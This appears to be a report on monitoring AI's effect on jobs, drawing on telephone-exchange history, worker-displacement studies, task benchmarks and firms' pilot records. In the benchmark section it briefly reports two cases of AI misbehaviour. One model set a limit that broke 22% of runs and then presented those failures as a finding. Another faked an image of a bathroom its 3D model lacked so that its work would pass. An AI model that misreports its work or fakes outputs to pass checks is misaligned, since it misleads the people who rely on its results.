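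Recessions may bring forward firms' decisions to automate. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu have argued that US employers shed routine jobs mainly in recessions and did not restore them in the recoveries. A firm with falling sales has to cut staff anyway, and reorganising is less disruptive when there is little work to do. But automation that needs heavy investment can slow in a slump, as the mechanisation of telephone exchanges did in the 1930s. AI software usually needs less capital from the firm that uses it than a telephone exchange did, so office work seems more likely to follow the pattern Jaimovich and Siu describe.

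### When demand makes up for automation

As with the phone company's agents, enough extra demand can preserve every job. How much demand grows depends on its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI lets each of 100 workers produce twice as much, labour is the firm's only cost, and the firm halves its price. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 41% and the firm needs 71 workers. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and it needs all 100. With an elasticity of 1.5, it needs 141.

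Rising demand helps workers only while the job still includes tasks that people do. Once AI handles an enquiry from start to finish, more enquiries require more computing but no additional human agents. An occupation can therefore grow while it is partly automated, then lose the protection of rising demand when AI takes over the last core task. Monitors need an estimate of demand elasticity for each occupation they watch, and should trust it less as the number of tasks left to people falls.

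### The telephone operators

The mechanisation of US telephone exchanges is one of the best-documented cases of abrupt automation. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 2% of the female workforce, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Dial telephones then let callers connect local calls themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) searched company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the date each city changed to dial, and compared these dates with census records.

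Inventors had built and refined an automatic telephone switching system by the early 1890s, and AT&T began experimenting with one in 1902, but for years it compared badly with operators on cost and performance. AT&T's engineers began recommending it for large cities in 1917. Each exchange then needed two or three years of preparation, including regulatory approval and new equipment, telephones and directories, for a changeover that took a few minutes.

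In cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over to mechanical switching all at once, the number of young women working as telephone operators had been growing moderately but fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the change. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, and was still 153,000 in 1940. An alarm based on national employment would have missed the local collapses of the 1920s. It would also have missed a change in who held the jobs. The number of operators who were young, white, American-born women, a group that had once filled most of the jobs, fell by about 60% in the 1930s.

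The women already working as operators lost most. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, since most changed their surname on marriage. The study compared these women with operators in cities that kept manual exchanges, and with other working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still working, the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation was about 10 points higher.

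Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, though some of these jobs paid less. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers had less use for them.

AT&T's preparation time would have given an observer two or three years' notice, and its operators left at rates of up to 40% a year. If AT&T had stopped hiring permanent staff, at that rate only 36% of the original operators would have remained after two years, and temporary workers could have covered much of the gap until the changeover. Many young women would then have avoided starting a job that was about to disappear. Older operators who wanted to stay would have benefited less, and they needed the notice to find other work.

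The automation of telephone operators is a poor guide to how much warning there will be before AI automates a sector. Replacing operators meant replacing a city's telephones. A firm can start using AI software without changing equipment on that scale, so its preparations may be shorter and harder to see. Feigenbaum and Gross think operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk today would. That is reassuring, but many of the young women found clerical work, and AI threatens clerical jobs at the same time as customer service.

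### Working backwards from the response

How early a warning must come depends on what people will do with it. The times below are rough planning figures and vary between countries.

| Response | What it involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An employer stops recruiting into the occupation | Changing the next hiring round | 1–6 months |
| A worker retrains | Finding and paying for a course, completing it, finding a job | 1–2½ years |
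| A government reforms a benefit | Legislation, funding, new payment systems | 1–3 years |
| A school-leaver chooses another degree | Applying, then three or four years of study | 4–5 years |

Delays in monitoring add to the time needed to respond. Suppose the data take two months to arrive, the monitor waits three more to rule out a blip, and the government needs another three to fund places on a 12-month course. If graduates then take three months to find work, 23 months pass between the first signal and the new job. Laws requiring advance notice of large layoffs typically give workers a few months at most.

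The definition of the event needs an earliest date as well as a deadline. A warning that employment will fall 15% below trend "within 12 months" is correct even if the fall comes a week later, which is too soon for the warning to be of much use to anyone. A forecast of a fall 12 to 24 months after the warning is more useful for retraining. An employer deciding whether to fill ten vacancies could use a window that starts after three months. The monitor can issue both forecasts, each with its own probability.

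Past forecasts did so badly on timing that few indicators are likely to give a school-leaver the four or five years that a degree takes. Shorter notice still has some value, since a first-year student can change course and lose only a year, and one about to graduate can apply for other jobs. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, told Vickers in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that market signals often come too late for workers deciding what to train for. He added that Britons who quit a job to retrain lose all their income. Many workers who believed a warning would therefore still have good reason to stay in their jobs until they lost them.

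Some policies have a delay built in. Vickers describes a British plan to guarantee paid work to eligible young people, but only after 18 months on benefits without earning or learning. A warning a year before layoffs would not make the guaranteed job available any sooner unless the government shortened that wait. New kinds of work may take even longer to appear. The article cites modelling by the Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, in which new tasks make up for the jobs lost to AI after five years in the most likely scenario and ten in the worst. If that is right, some people will finish retraining before there are enough jobs for them, and will need income support as well as courses.

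### Who gains most from notice

Edin and colleagues compared Swedes who were working in 1985 in occupations that later shrank with other workers of the same age, sex, education, income and location. Between 1986 and 2013, those in the declining occupations lost 2% to 5% of their total earnings, equivalent to 7 to 17 months' average pay. Time spent unemployed accounted for about a third of the employment they lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

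Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation did much worse than average, losing 8% to 11%, or more than two years' pay. Edin and colleagues note that a simple economic model predicts the opposite, because the best typists, for example, have the most to lose by becoming cashiers. They attribute the result to less able workers finding it harder to change occupation. Losses were also larger in recessions.

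These occupations declined slowly, and employers could often shrink them through retirement and reduced hiring. Sudden job loss tends to cost workers more. An earlier version of the study, by Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019), cites research that puts the losses from mass layoffs at 4% to 6% of annual earnings in Sweden and 7% to 14% in the United States. It also estimates that gradual decline cost American workers about as much as it cost Swedish workers, or possibly less. Part of the difference between gradual decline and mass layoffs may come from having time to adjust, which an early warning would provide. Time can't explain all of it, because mass layoffs also damage the local economy and the studies measure losses over different periods.

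The lowest-paid workers would gain the most from early warning, but they are the least likely to have savings to live on while they retrain. A warning sent to everyone in an occupation would mostly help its better-paid members unless it came with financial support.

Notice is also more useful to workers who have few other jobs to move to. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) models the US labour market as a network of 464 occupations, linked according to how often workers moved between them from 2010 to 2017. At each step, some workers in each occupation lose their jobs, vacancies open, and each unemployed worker applies for one job. The chance that a worker applies to a given occupation is proportional to its number of vacancies multiplied by the strength of its link to the worker's own occupation. A worker is therefore as likely to apply to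 an occupation with 20 vacancies and a link of 0.10 as to one with 100 vacancies and a link of 0.02.

The model then shifts demand between occupations according to Frey and Osborne's automation scores. Unemployment stays raised for about a decade and is roughly 25% higher than if workers could move freely between all occupations. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same automation score, 0.72, but in the simulation long-term unemployment rises by 19% among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides. A government with too few training places could therefore favor dispatchers over pharmacy aides, which it would have no reason to do based on automation scores alone.

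People in occupations that AI barely affects may also need a warning. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' example, statistical technicians are more likely than childcare workers to lose their work to software, but can move into a range of safer jobs. Childcare workers could face a greater risk of unemployment because people displaced from other occupations compete for their jobs.

The specific results depend on Frey and Osborne's scores, which did poorly as forecasts. The model also assumes that workers can move anywhere in the country and that no new occupations appear. The map of job moves is still useful without those scores. A monitor who expects customer service employment to fall can look up which occupations those workers have moved into in the past, remove the ones that AI also threatens, and compare the vacancies in the rest with the number of people likely to need them.

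## Reading task-level benchmarks

An AI system must be able to do a task before it can take it over from a worker, so results on capability tests can change earlier than any other signal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Many AI benchmarks consist of exam questions or programming problems, which reveal little about whether AI could replace a bookkeeper. Since 2025, researchers have also built benchmarks from work that people did for pay. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) justify theirs, *GDPval*, by arguing that figures on adoption and growth come too late to show what a new technology can do, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

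### Building a benchmark for one occupation

Suppose a monitor wants to know how much of a bookkeeper's work AI can do. The monitor can start with the O*NET task list and ask working bookkeepers to estimate how many hours a week they spend on each task. The monitor then collects real examples of each task, with the original request, its files and the finished work, and gives an AI system the same request and files. Other experienced bookkeepers compare the two results and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. The results are unlabeled because graders who knew which one came from AI might mark it up or down.

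A task's success rate is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. To score the whole occupation, the monitor weights each task's rate by the working hours spent on it, as in this table of invented figures.

| Task | Hours a week | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and match invoices | 16 | 60% | 95% |
| Reconcile bank accounts | 12 | 30% | 80% |
| Telephone customers who pay late | 8 | 0% | 10% |
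| Prepare monthly accounts | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| Weighted average | 40 | 38% | 73% |

The rise from 38% to 73% would be the signal. The table also shows what work would be left for people. In an office with five bookkeepers, calls to late payers take a total of 40 hours a week. That is a full-time job, and the newer model could do very little of it.

The number of examples limits what the monitor can detect. With 100 examples, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With five, one more success raises the score by 20 points. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review of one result costs $86 on average, based on median wages. Having three experts grade each of 100 results would cost about $26,000 per model for one occupation, or $1.3 million for a watch list of 50.

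The tasks, tools and spending limit should stay the same from one model to the next. If the monitor improves the set-up, they have to retest an older model with it. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a higher score is due to better AI and how much to the improved set-up.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval comes close to this design, though it spreads its tasks across many occupations. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US economic output, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, and linked each one to the O*NET list. Each task went through an average of five reviews to check that it was realistic.

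The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and model results, taking over an hour per comparison. When GDPval came out in autumn 2025, they judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the human's or better. That score is too old to estimate what late-2026 models can do. Five tasks are also too few to support a warning about a single occupation, although the 220 together can show a trend across office work.

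The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on entire freelance projects, such as an architectural plan or an animated advertisement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers and kept 240 projects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Graders compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

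When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI system had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports November scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 240 projects, so Fable 5.2's score represents 99 successes and has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Opus 5.5 succeeded on one more project than GPT-6 Astra.

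Some of the rise in scores since launch came from a better test set-up. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a spending limit of $30 per project for the original tests. The July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The rise in scores therefore probably overstates how much the models themselves improved. But employers can use the better set-up too, so the total improvement matters most for a warning system.

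The automation rate hides early progress, because a nearly acceptable project counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also have graders compare AI results with one another, and turn the outcomes into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. They fix the human professionals' score at 1,000, and a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that a model with a score of E matches the professional is then:

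p = 1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − E)/400))

A model with a score of 400 would match the professional on 3% of projects, rising to 9% at 600, 24% at 800 and 50% at 1,000. Steady gains of 200 points therefore barely change the automation rate at first, then seem to produce a sudden leap. Someone who monitored only that rate would lose much of the available lead time.

Neither benchmark tests live conversation. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes customer service and tutoring. Anyone monitoring the automation of call-centre work would learn little from either score and would have to build a separate test.

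### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, points out that this is not how long the model can work unattended. A model may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

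According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model tries each task about eight times. A curve fitted to the results then gives the chance of success for a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's horizon and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time at three-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only at tasks that take a person about seven minutes. An employer who needs near-perfect reliability would care much more about the seven minutes than the 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

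*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at four minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low.

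METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and too few long ones remained to distinguish between strong models. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours from its trend. A monitor who set an alarm at, say, 40 hours could not have told in spring 2026 whether a model had crossed that threshold.

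METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

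Time horizons are most relevant to programmers, because the original tasks all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation, since AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. The measure also assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. That held in GDPval, where models did best on tasks of under two hours. But the Center for AI Safety found that performance on the Remote Labor Index didn't decline as tasks got longer. Models could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A monitor therefore can't apply a horizon measured on software to graphic designers.

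### The AI Security Institute's trial

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *AI and the future of work*, tested how much AI helps non-specialists. It took O*NET's general work activities, which are common to many occupations, and picked the most widespread one in each of four categories: monitoring processes or surroundings, drafting and specifying equipment, planning work, and explaining information to others. It wrote a task for each that needed no specialist knowledge and randomly assigned the tasks among 500 people recruited online. A random subset of these people could use a language model from early 2025. AI programs graded all the answers, and people graded some as a check.

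People with AI scored 25% more points on average and 61% more points per minute, but the gains varied greatly by task. AI improved the quality of monitoring and drafting by 22% and 23%, with no significant change in time. It made no significant difference to planning. On the explaining task, it left quality unchanged but cut the time by 42%, which roughly doubled points per minute. That was the only task with a significant gain in points per minute, so it would be a mistake to apply the 61% average to an occupation that consists mostly of planning.

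The trial used random assignment, so the differences come from AI and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. It has two weaknesses as an early warning. It measured workers using a tool, and faster work is only indirect evidence that an employer could manage without the worker. The four activities also occur in all 412 of Britain's official occupational groups, so the results cannot show which occupation will shrink first. The institute plans to cover more activities and to test AI agents on the tasks with minimal human input. The agents' scores would be much closer to a measure of automation.

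### Official measures of exposure

Benchmarks cover a small part of the economy, so a monitor needs a way to extend their results to untested occupations. Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks by how much time AI could save. OECD (2026) instead compares the abilities an occupation requires with those AI has, across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. In the resulting AI Capability Gap index, a smaller gap means higher potential exposure.

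Suppose a job requires level 4 in language and level 3 in social interaction on an invented five-point scale, and current AI is at level 4 in language and level 2 in social interaction. AI meets the job's language requirement but is one level short in social interaction. If a new model reaches level 3 in social interaction, that gap closes for this job and for every other job with the same requirements. This approach is useful for a warning system because analysts can update nine ratings of AI far more quickly than thousands of ratings of tasks.

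The OECD finds the smallest gaps between AI capabilities and job requirements in administrative work and routine information processing, and the largest in jobs that require judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. Some occupations are more exposed to robots and machine vision than to language models, so a monitor should track the capability domains separately. The average gap across nine domains could be small even for a job in which AI lacks one indispensable ability. The measure covers a horizon of 5 to 10 years so, like other exposure scores, it is better suited to a watch list than to a warning tied to a specific date.

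The US Bureau of Labor Statistics released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* on 27 August 2026, among its publications on employment projections. If an industry objects to being listed as exposed, a monitoring office can point to this official list, which it did not draw up itself. But the categories predate the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to 41.3%. The office could use them to choose which occupations to test, and its own benchmarks to find out when AI's abilities in those occupations change.

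### The cost of checking

A success rate becomes more informative when the monitor converts it into working time. Suppose a task takes a person 5 hours. With AI, the person spends 1 hour checking the output and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. If the success rate is p, the expected human time in hours is:

1 + (1 − p) × 5

Suppose a task takes 5 hours by hand, and a worker spends 1 hour checking the AI's attempt and redoes the task by hand if the attempt failed. The task then takes 3.5 hours on average if the AI succeeds 50% of the time, and 1.5 hours if it succeeds 90% of the time. If the amount of work stayed the same, a team of 100 people who did only this task would shrink to 70 at the 50% success rate and 30 at the 90% rate. At 20%, the average is 5 hours, so the AI saves no labour. In general, AI starts to save labour when its success rate exceeds the checking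 time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation with measured times. Their tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes, and a review took 109, so the break-even success rate is about 27%. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the experts down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts, but checking and redoing the work took nearly all of the time this saved. If the success rate rose to 90% and the other times stayed the same, an expert would spend 149 minutes per task instead of 404.

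The formula assumes that the person catches every failure. Suppose one bad result in ten gets through, and each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix. At a 50% success rate, the expected time rises from 3.5 hours to 4.25, and half of the saving disappears. At 90%, it rises only from 1.5 hours to 1.65. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. They also leave out the time supervisors spend checking people's work, an omission that makes AI look worse by comparison.

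The success rate has to be weighted by working time here too. Suppose half of the tasks take 1 hour and half take 9, still averaging 5, and the AI gets every short task right and every long one wrong. It succeeds on 50% of tasks, but the expected human time is 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5 hours, compared with 5 hours without AI. Weighted by working time, its success rate is only 10%, and using 10% in the formula gives the correct 5.5 hours.

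Checking time matters more as AI becomes more reliable. At a 90% success rate, cutting the check from an hour to 30 minutes lowers the expected time to 1 hour, while raising the success rate to 95% lowers it only to 1.25 hours. A monitor should therefore record how long graders take, since quicker checks could make automation worthwhile even when benchmark scores are flat.

### How benchmarks mislead

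Benchmark instructions are usually clearer than instructions at work. GDPval supplies the full context of each task, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. If these are the harder parts of an occupation, a model's GDPval score will overstate how well it can do the job.

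A model can earn a respectable average score even if none of its work is usable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks from their employer, Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

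Automated grading can inflate scores too. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it graded their work as a whole rather than with an algorithm. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human graders on older models. The judge then gave two newer models scores of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so people monitoring a sector could use one to decide which models deserve an expensive human review.

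None of these scores reflects legal requirements or the need for physical work. A model may draft a perfect set of accounts that a qualified accountant still has to sign, or plan a repair that somebody still has to carry out. The monitor can partly correct for this by marking the tasks that a person must do by law and counting AI's success on them as zero until the law changes.

AI companies may also train their models on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell within an important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies target anyway. Such training misleads a warning system only if the model gets better at the test without getting better at the real work. OpenAI has published the instructions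 and files for all 220 tasks behind GDPval's scores, whereas 230 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects are private. A government that builds a benchmark should keep most of it private too.

Most of these faults make scores too high, so low scores are fairly trustworthy. A model that fails with complete instructions and all the necessary files is unlikely to succeed in a disorganised office. The main exception is a poor set-up, such as one that gives the model too little time or money. Low scores can also go out of date quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November 2026, so an annual test could have missed the change for months.

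Repeated benchmarks can also show when AI overcame a technical barrier, which Frey and Osborne's probabilities could not. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Analysts with the same kind of records for bookkeeping would know which model first reconciled accounts to a professional standard, and could measure how many months passed before firms began using it.

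### From scores to jobs

No study has yet shown that a rise in any of these scores predicts later AI use or job losses in the occupations concerned. Epoch AI's charts are one example of a firm handing a task to a model after it became good enough, but this was a single task at an organisation that studies AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* tests whether the earlier trend in time horizons predicted the results of later models, but states that such a test cannot show when customers will replace the software they buy.

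The timing so far fits either a long delay or no effect. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, while layoffs in the United States barely changed. But most of that rise came after July, and in Denmark the staffing shortfall at firms that adopted AI took years to become large.

Researchers could run a better test with existing data. GDPval has results for each of its 44 occupations, so they could check whether AI use grew faster, or hiring slowed more, in the occupations where scores had risen most. With 44 occupations and five tasks in each, the study could detect only a strong relationship. More tasks per occupation would help, as would using observed exposure to measure AI use.

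Until somebody does this, a monitor has no basis for turning a benchmark score into a probability of job losses. It can still use the checking calculation to decide where to look next. Once AI's success rate, weighted by working time, passes the break-even point for an occupation's main tasks, firms have a reason to try using AI, and the monitor can start asking the largest employers whether they have done so.

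## Reading pilots and records of use

A firm that says it uses AI may only be trying it out, so the monitor needs details of each deployment. The monitor can use AI companies' records of what customers do with their models, along with surveys of workers and firms, to find out how widespread AI use is across the whole occupation.

### When a trial becomes a replacement

During a trial, a firm keeps enough people to do all the work without AI. It often starts with easy cases and has somebody check most of the answers. If the system disappoints, the firm can switch it off and lose little. A deployment has replaced labour once the firm can no longer switch it off so easily, because it has left posts empty, dismissed staff or ended a contract with an outside call centre. It is therefore useful to ask employers how many people they would have to hire if the system stopped working for good. The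 answer may be "none" at a bank that gives an AI assistant to all 5,000 of its agents, and "half our staff" at a small travel agency.

Employers may not know the answer or want to give it, so the monitor should also record five facts about each pilot.

| Fact | Typical of a trial | Typical of a deployment that replaces labour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases closed without a person | Low, or high for one easy type of case | High for the main types of case |
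| Error and return rates | Staff catch errors before customers see them | The firm measures the rates and accepts them |
| Cost per case | Unknown, or no lower than before | Lower, even after repeat contacts and checks |
| Contract length | A few months, with an easy exit | A year or more, with a minimum volume |
| Vacant posts | The firm fills them as before | The firm leaves them empty or abolishes them |

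The share of cases closed without a person should be calculated over all enquiries. A system that handles 80% of password resets handles only 4% of all enquiries if resets make up 5% of them. The share can also count customers who gave up as closed cases. The return rate, which is the share of closed cases in which the customer comes back with the same problem, catches some of these failures. Reviewing a random sample of closed cases would catch more.

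These figures determine the cost per case. Suppose an agent costs $6 per enquiry, an AI system costs $0.80, and the system tries every enquiry first. It closes 60% of them without a person, but 15% of those customers come back, so agents still handle 49% of all enquiries. The average cost is $0.80 + 0.49 × $6, or $3.74. But the enquiries left to agents are probably harder. If they take 30% longer than the old average, the cost rises to $4.62, and the firm still needs 64% of its former agent hours, rather than the 40% that the closure rate alone would suggest.

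A long contract shows that a firm expects to keep the system, but not that it expects to employ fewer people. The firm's plans for vacant posts are the most direct evidence about staffing, and they usually come before layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 companies are current customers, so the interviews leave out firms that tried AI and gave it up.

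Firms also publicise successful pilots more than failed ones. To avoid counting only the successes, a monitor can choose the employers first, such as the 20 largest in the occupation, ask each about every pilot it has run, including those it abandoned, and weight the answers by employment. If 30% of agents leave their employer each year, and firms with a tenth of the jobs replace none of them, employment in the occupation will fall about 3% below trend in a year. A 15% fall without layoffs would require firms with half of the jobs to do the same. The monitor can use this calculation to judge whether a few well-known cases could add up to sudden automation.

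### Klarna, driverless taxis and Anthropic

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. The system was already handling most chats when outsiders heard of it, so the announcement gave the agents almost no warning. Many of them worked for outside contractors, so observers might not have connected their layoffs with Klarna.

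Klarna also stopped hiring for most other jobs. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that staff numbers had fallen from 4,500 to 3,500 in about a year because the company did not replace people who left. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of customer service, and that Klarna was recruiting human agents again. The recruitment began with a very small pilot and the assistant stayed in service, though many people took the news as proof that the automation had failed. That November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before. A monitor who had cancelled a warning in May would have mistaken a partial correction for a reversal. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look efficient.

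Driverless taxis took much longer to get from trial to service. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began carrying members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017, with a human driver ready to take over. It opened a driverless service to everyone there three and a half years later, in October 2020. In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permit. By the time General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, Waymo had opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

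In ride-hailing, a trip with nobody at the wheel is the equivalent of a case closed without a person, and regulators' permits show when a company may start selling such trips. Staffing changes are harder to see because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so there are no layoffs or unfilled vacancies to count. A monitor would have to look for fewer trips or lower earnings per driver. The Cruise case also shows that one accident can remove an operator within weeks, so a monitor should record each operator separately from the technology.

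Anthropic reports in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Its workforce did not shrink, but junior posts became a smaller share of its technical hiring, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy.

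Agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, but they did not replace six employees, partly because people had to supervise them. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hours of AI use are therefore a poor measure of displacement. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. It may indicate what kinds of people other firms will want to hire, but a fast-growing AI company is probably a poor guide to how many people an insurer will need.

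### How Anthropic calculates observed exposure

An AI company's records cover everyone who uses its models, whereas case studies cover only a few employers. Anthropic publishes summaries of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the O*NET tasks they most resemble. In a March 2026 Anthropic report, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined the index with two other sources to calculate a measure called observed exposure.

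Anthropic started with the tasks of about 800 occupations in O*NET and picked out those that Eloundou and colleagues had given an exposure score above 0. A task counted as covered if it also passed a minimum level of work-related use in the Claude records from August and November 2025. Tasks below that level counted as zero. If O*NET listed several nearly identical tasks, Anthropic divided the recorded use among them.

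Each covered task then received a weight. Fully automated use got a weight of 1 and assisted use, in which a person works through the task with AI, got 0.5. The occupation's score is the average of these weights, with each task counting in proportion to the time workers spend on it:

observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight)

The table works this out for an invented claims clerk.

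| Tasks | Share of time | Recorded use | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter data from claim forms | 40% | Automated | 1 | 0.40 |
| Draft letters to customers | 30% | Assisted | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspect damaged goods | 30% | None | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.55 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.55. A job in which AI automated 10% of the time and assisted with the other 90% would get the same score, though its workers might face a very different risk. If the firm later automated the letters too, the clerk's score would rise to 0.70, even though AI covered no more tasks. A monitor should record the automated and assisted shares as well as the total score.

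If another clerk spent half as long on forms and letters, and the rest of the week on inspections, the score would be 0.275. Bouquet (2026) estimates such time shares from how often workers do each task.

The half weight for assisted use is a judgement, but some evidence supports weighting it below automated use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks, and grew where they used it most for assistance. This finding doesn't show that the weight should be exactly half. The clerk would score 0.40 if assisted use had a weight of 0, and 0.70 if it had a weight of 1. Anthropic reports that the ranking of occupations hardly changed under many such choices, which is reassuring for a watch list, but the weight could determine whether an alarm set at 0.50 goes off.

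### What counts as automated use

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the person hands over a task with little or no further input. Examples include asking Claude to translate a document, or asking for an email and then for a more casual version. "Automated" does not mean that nobody is involved, since the person may check the result carefully before using it.

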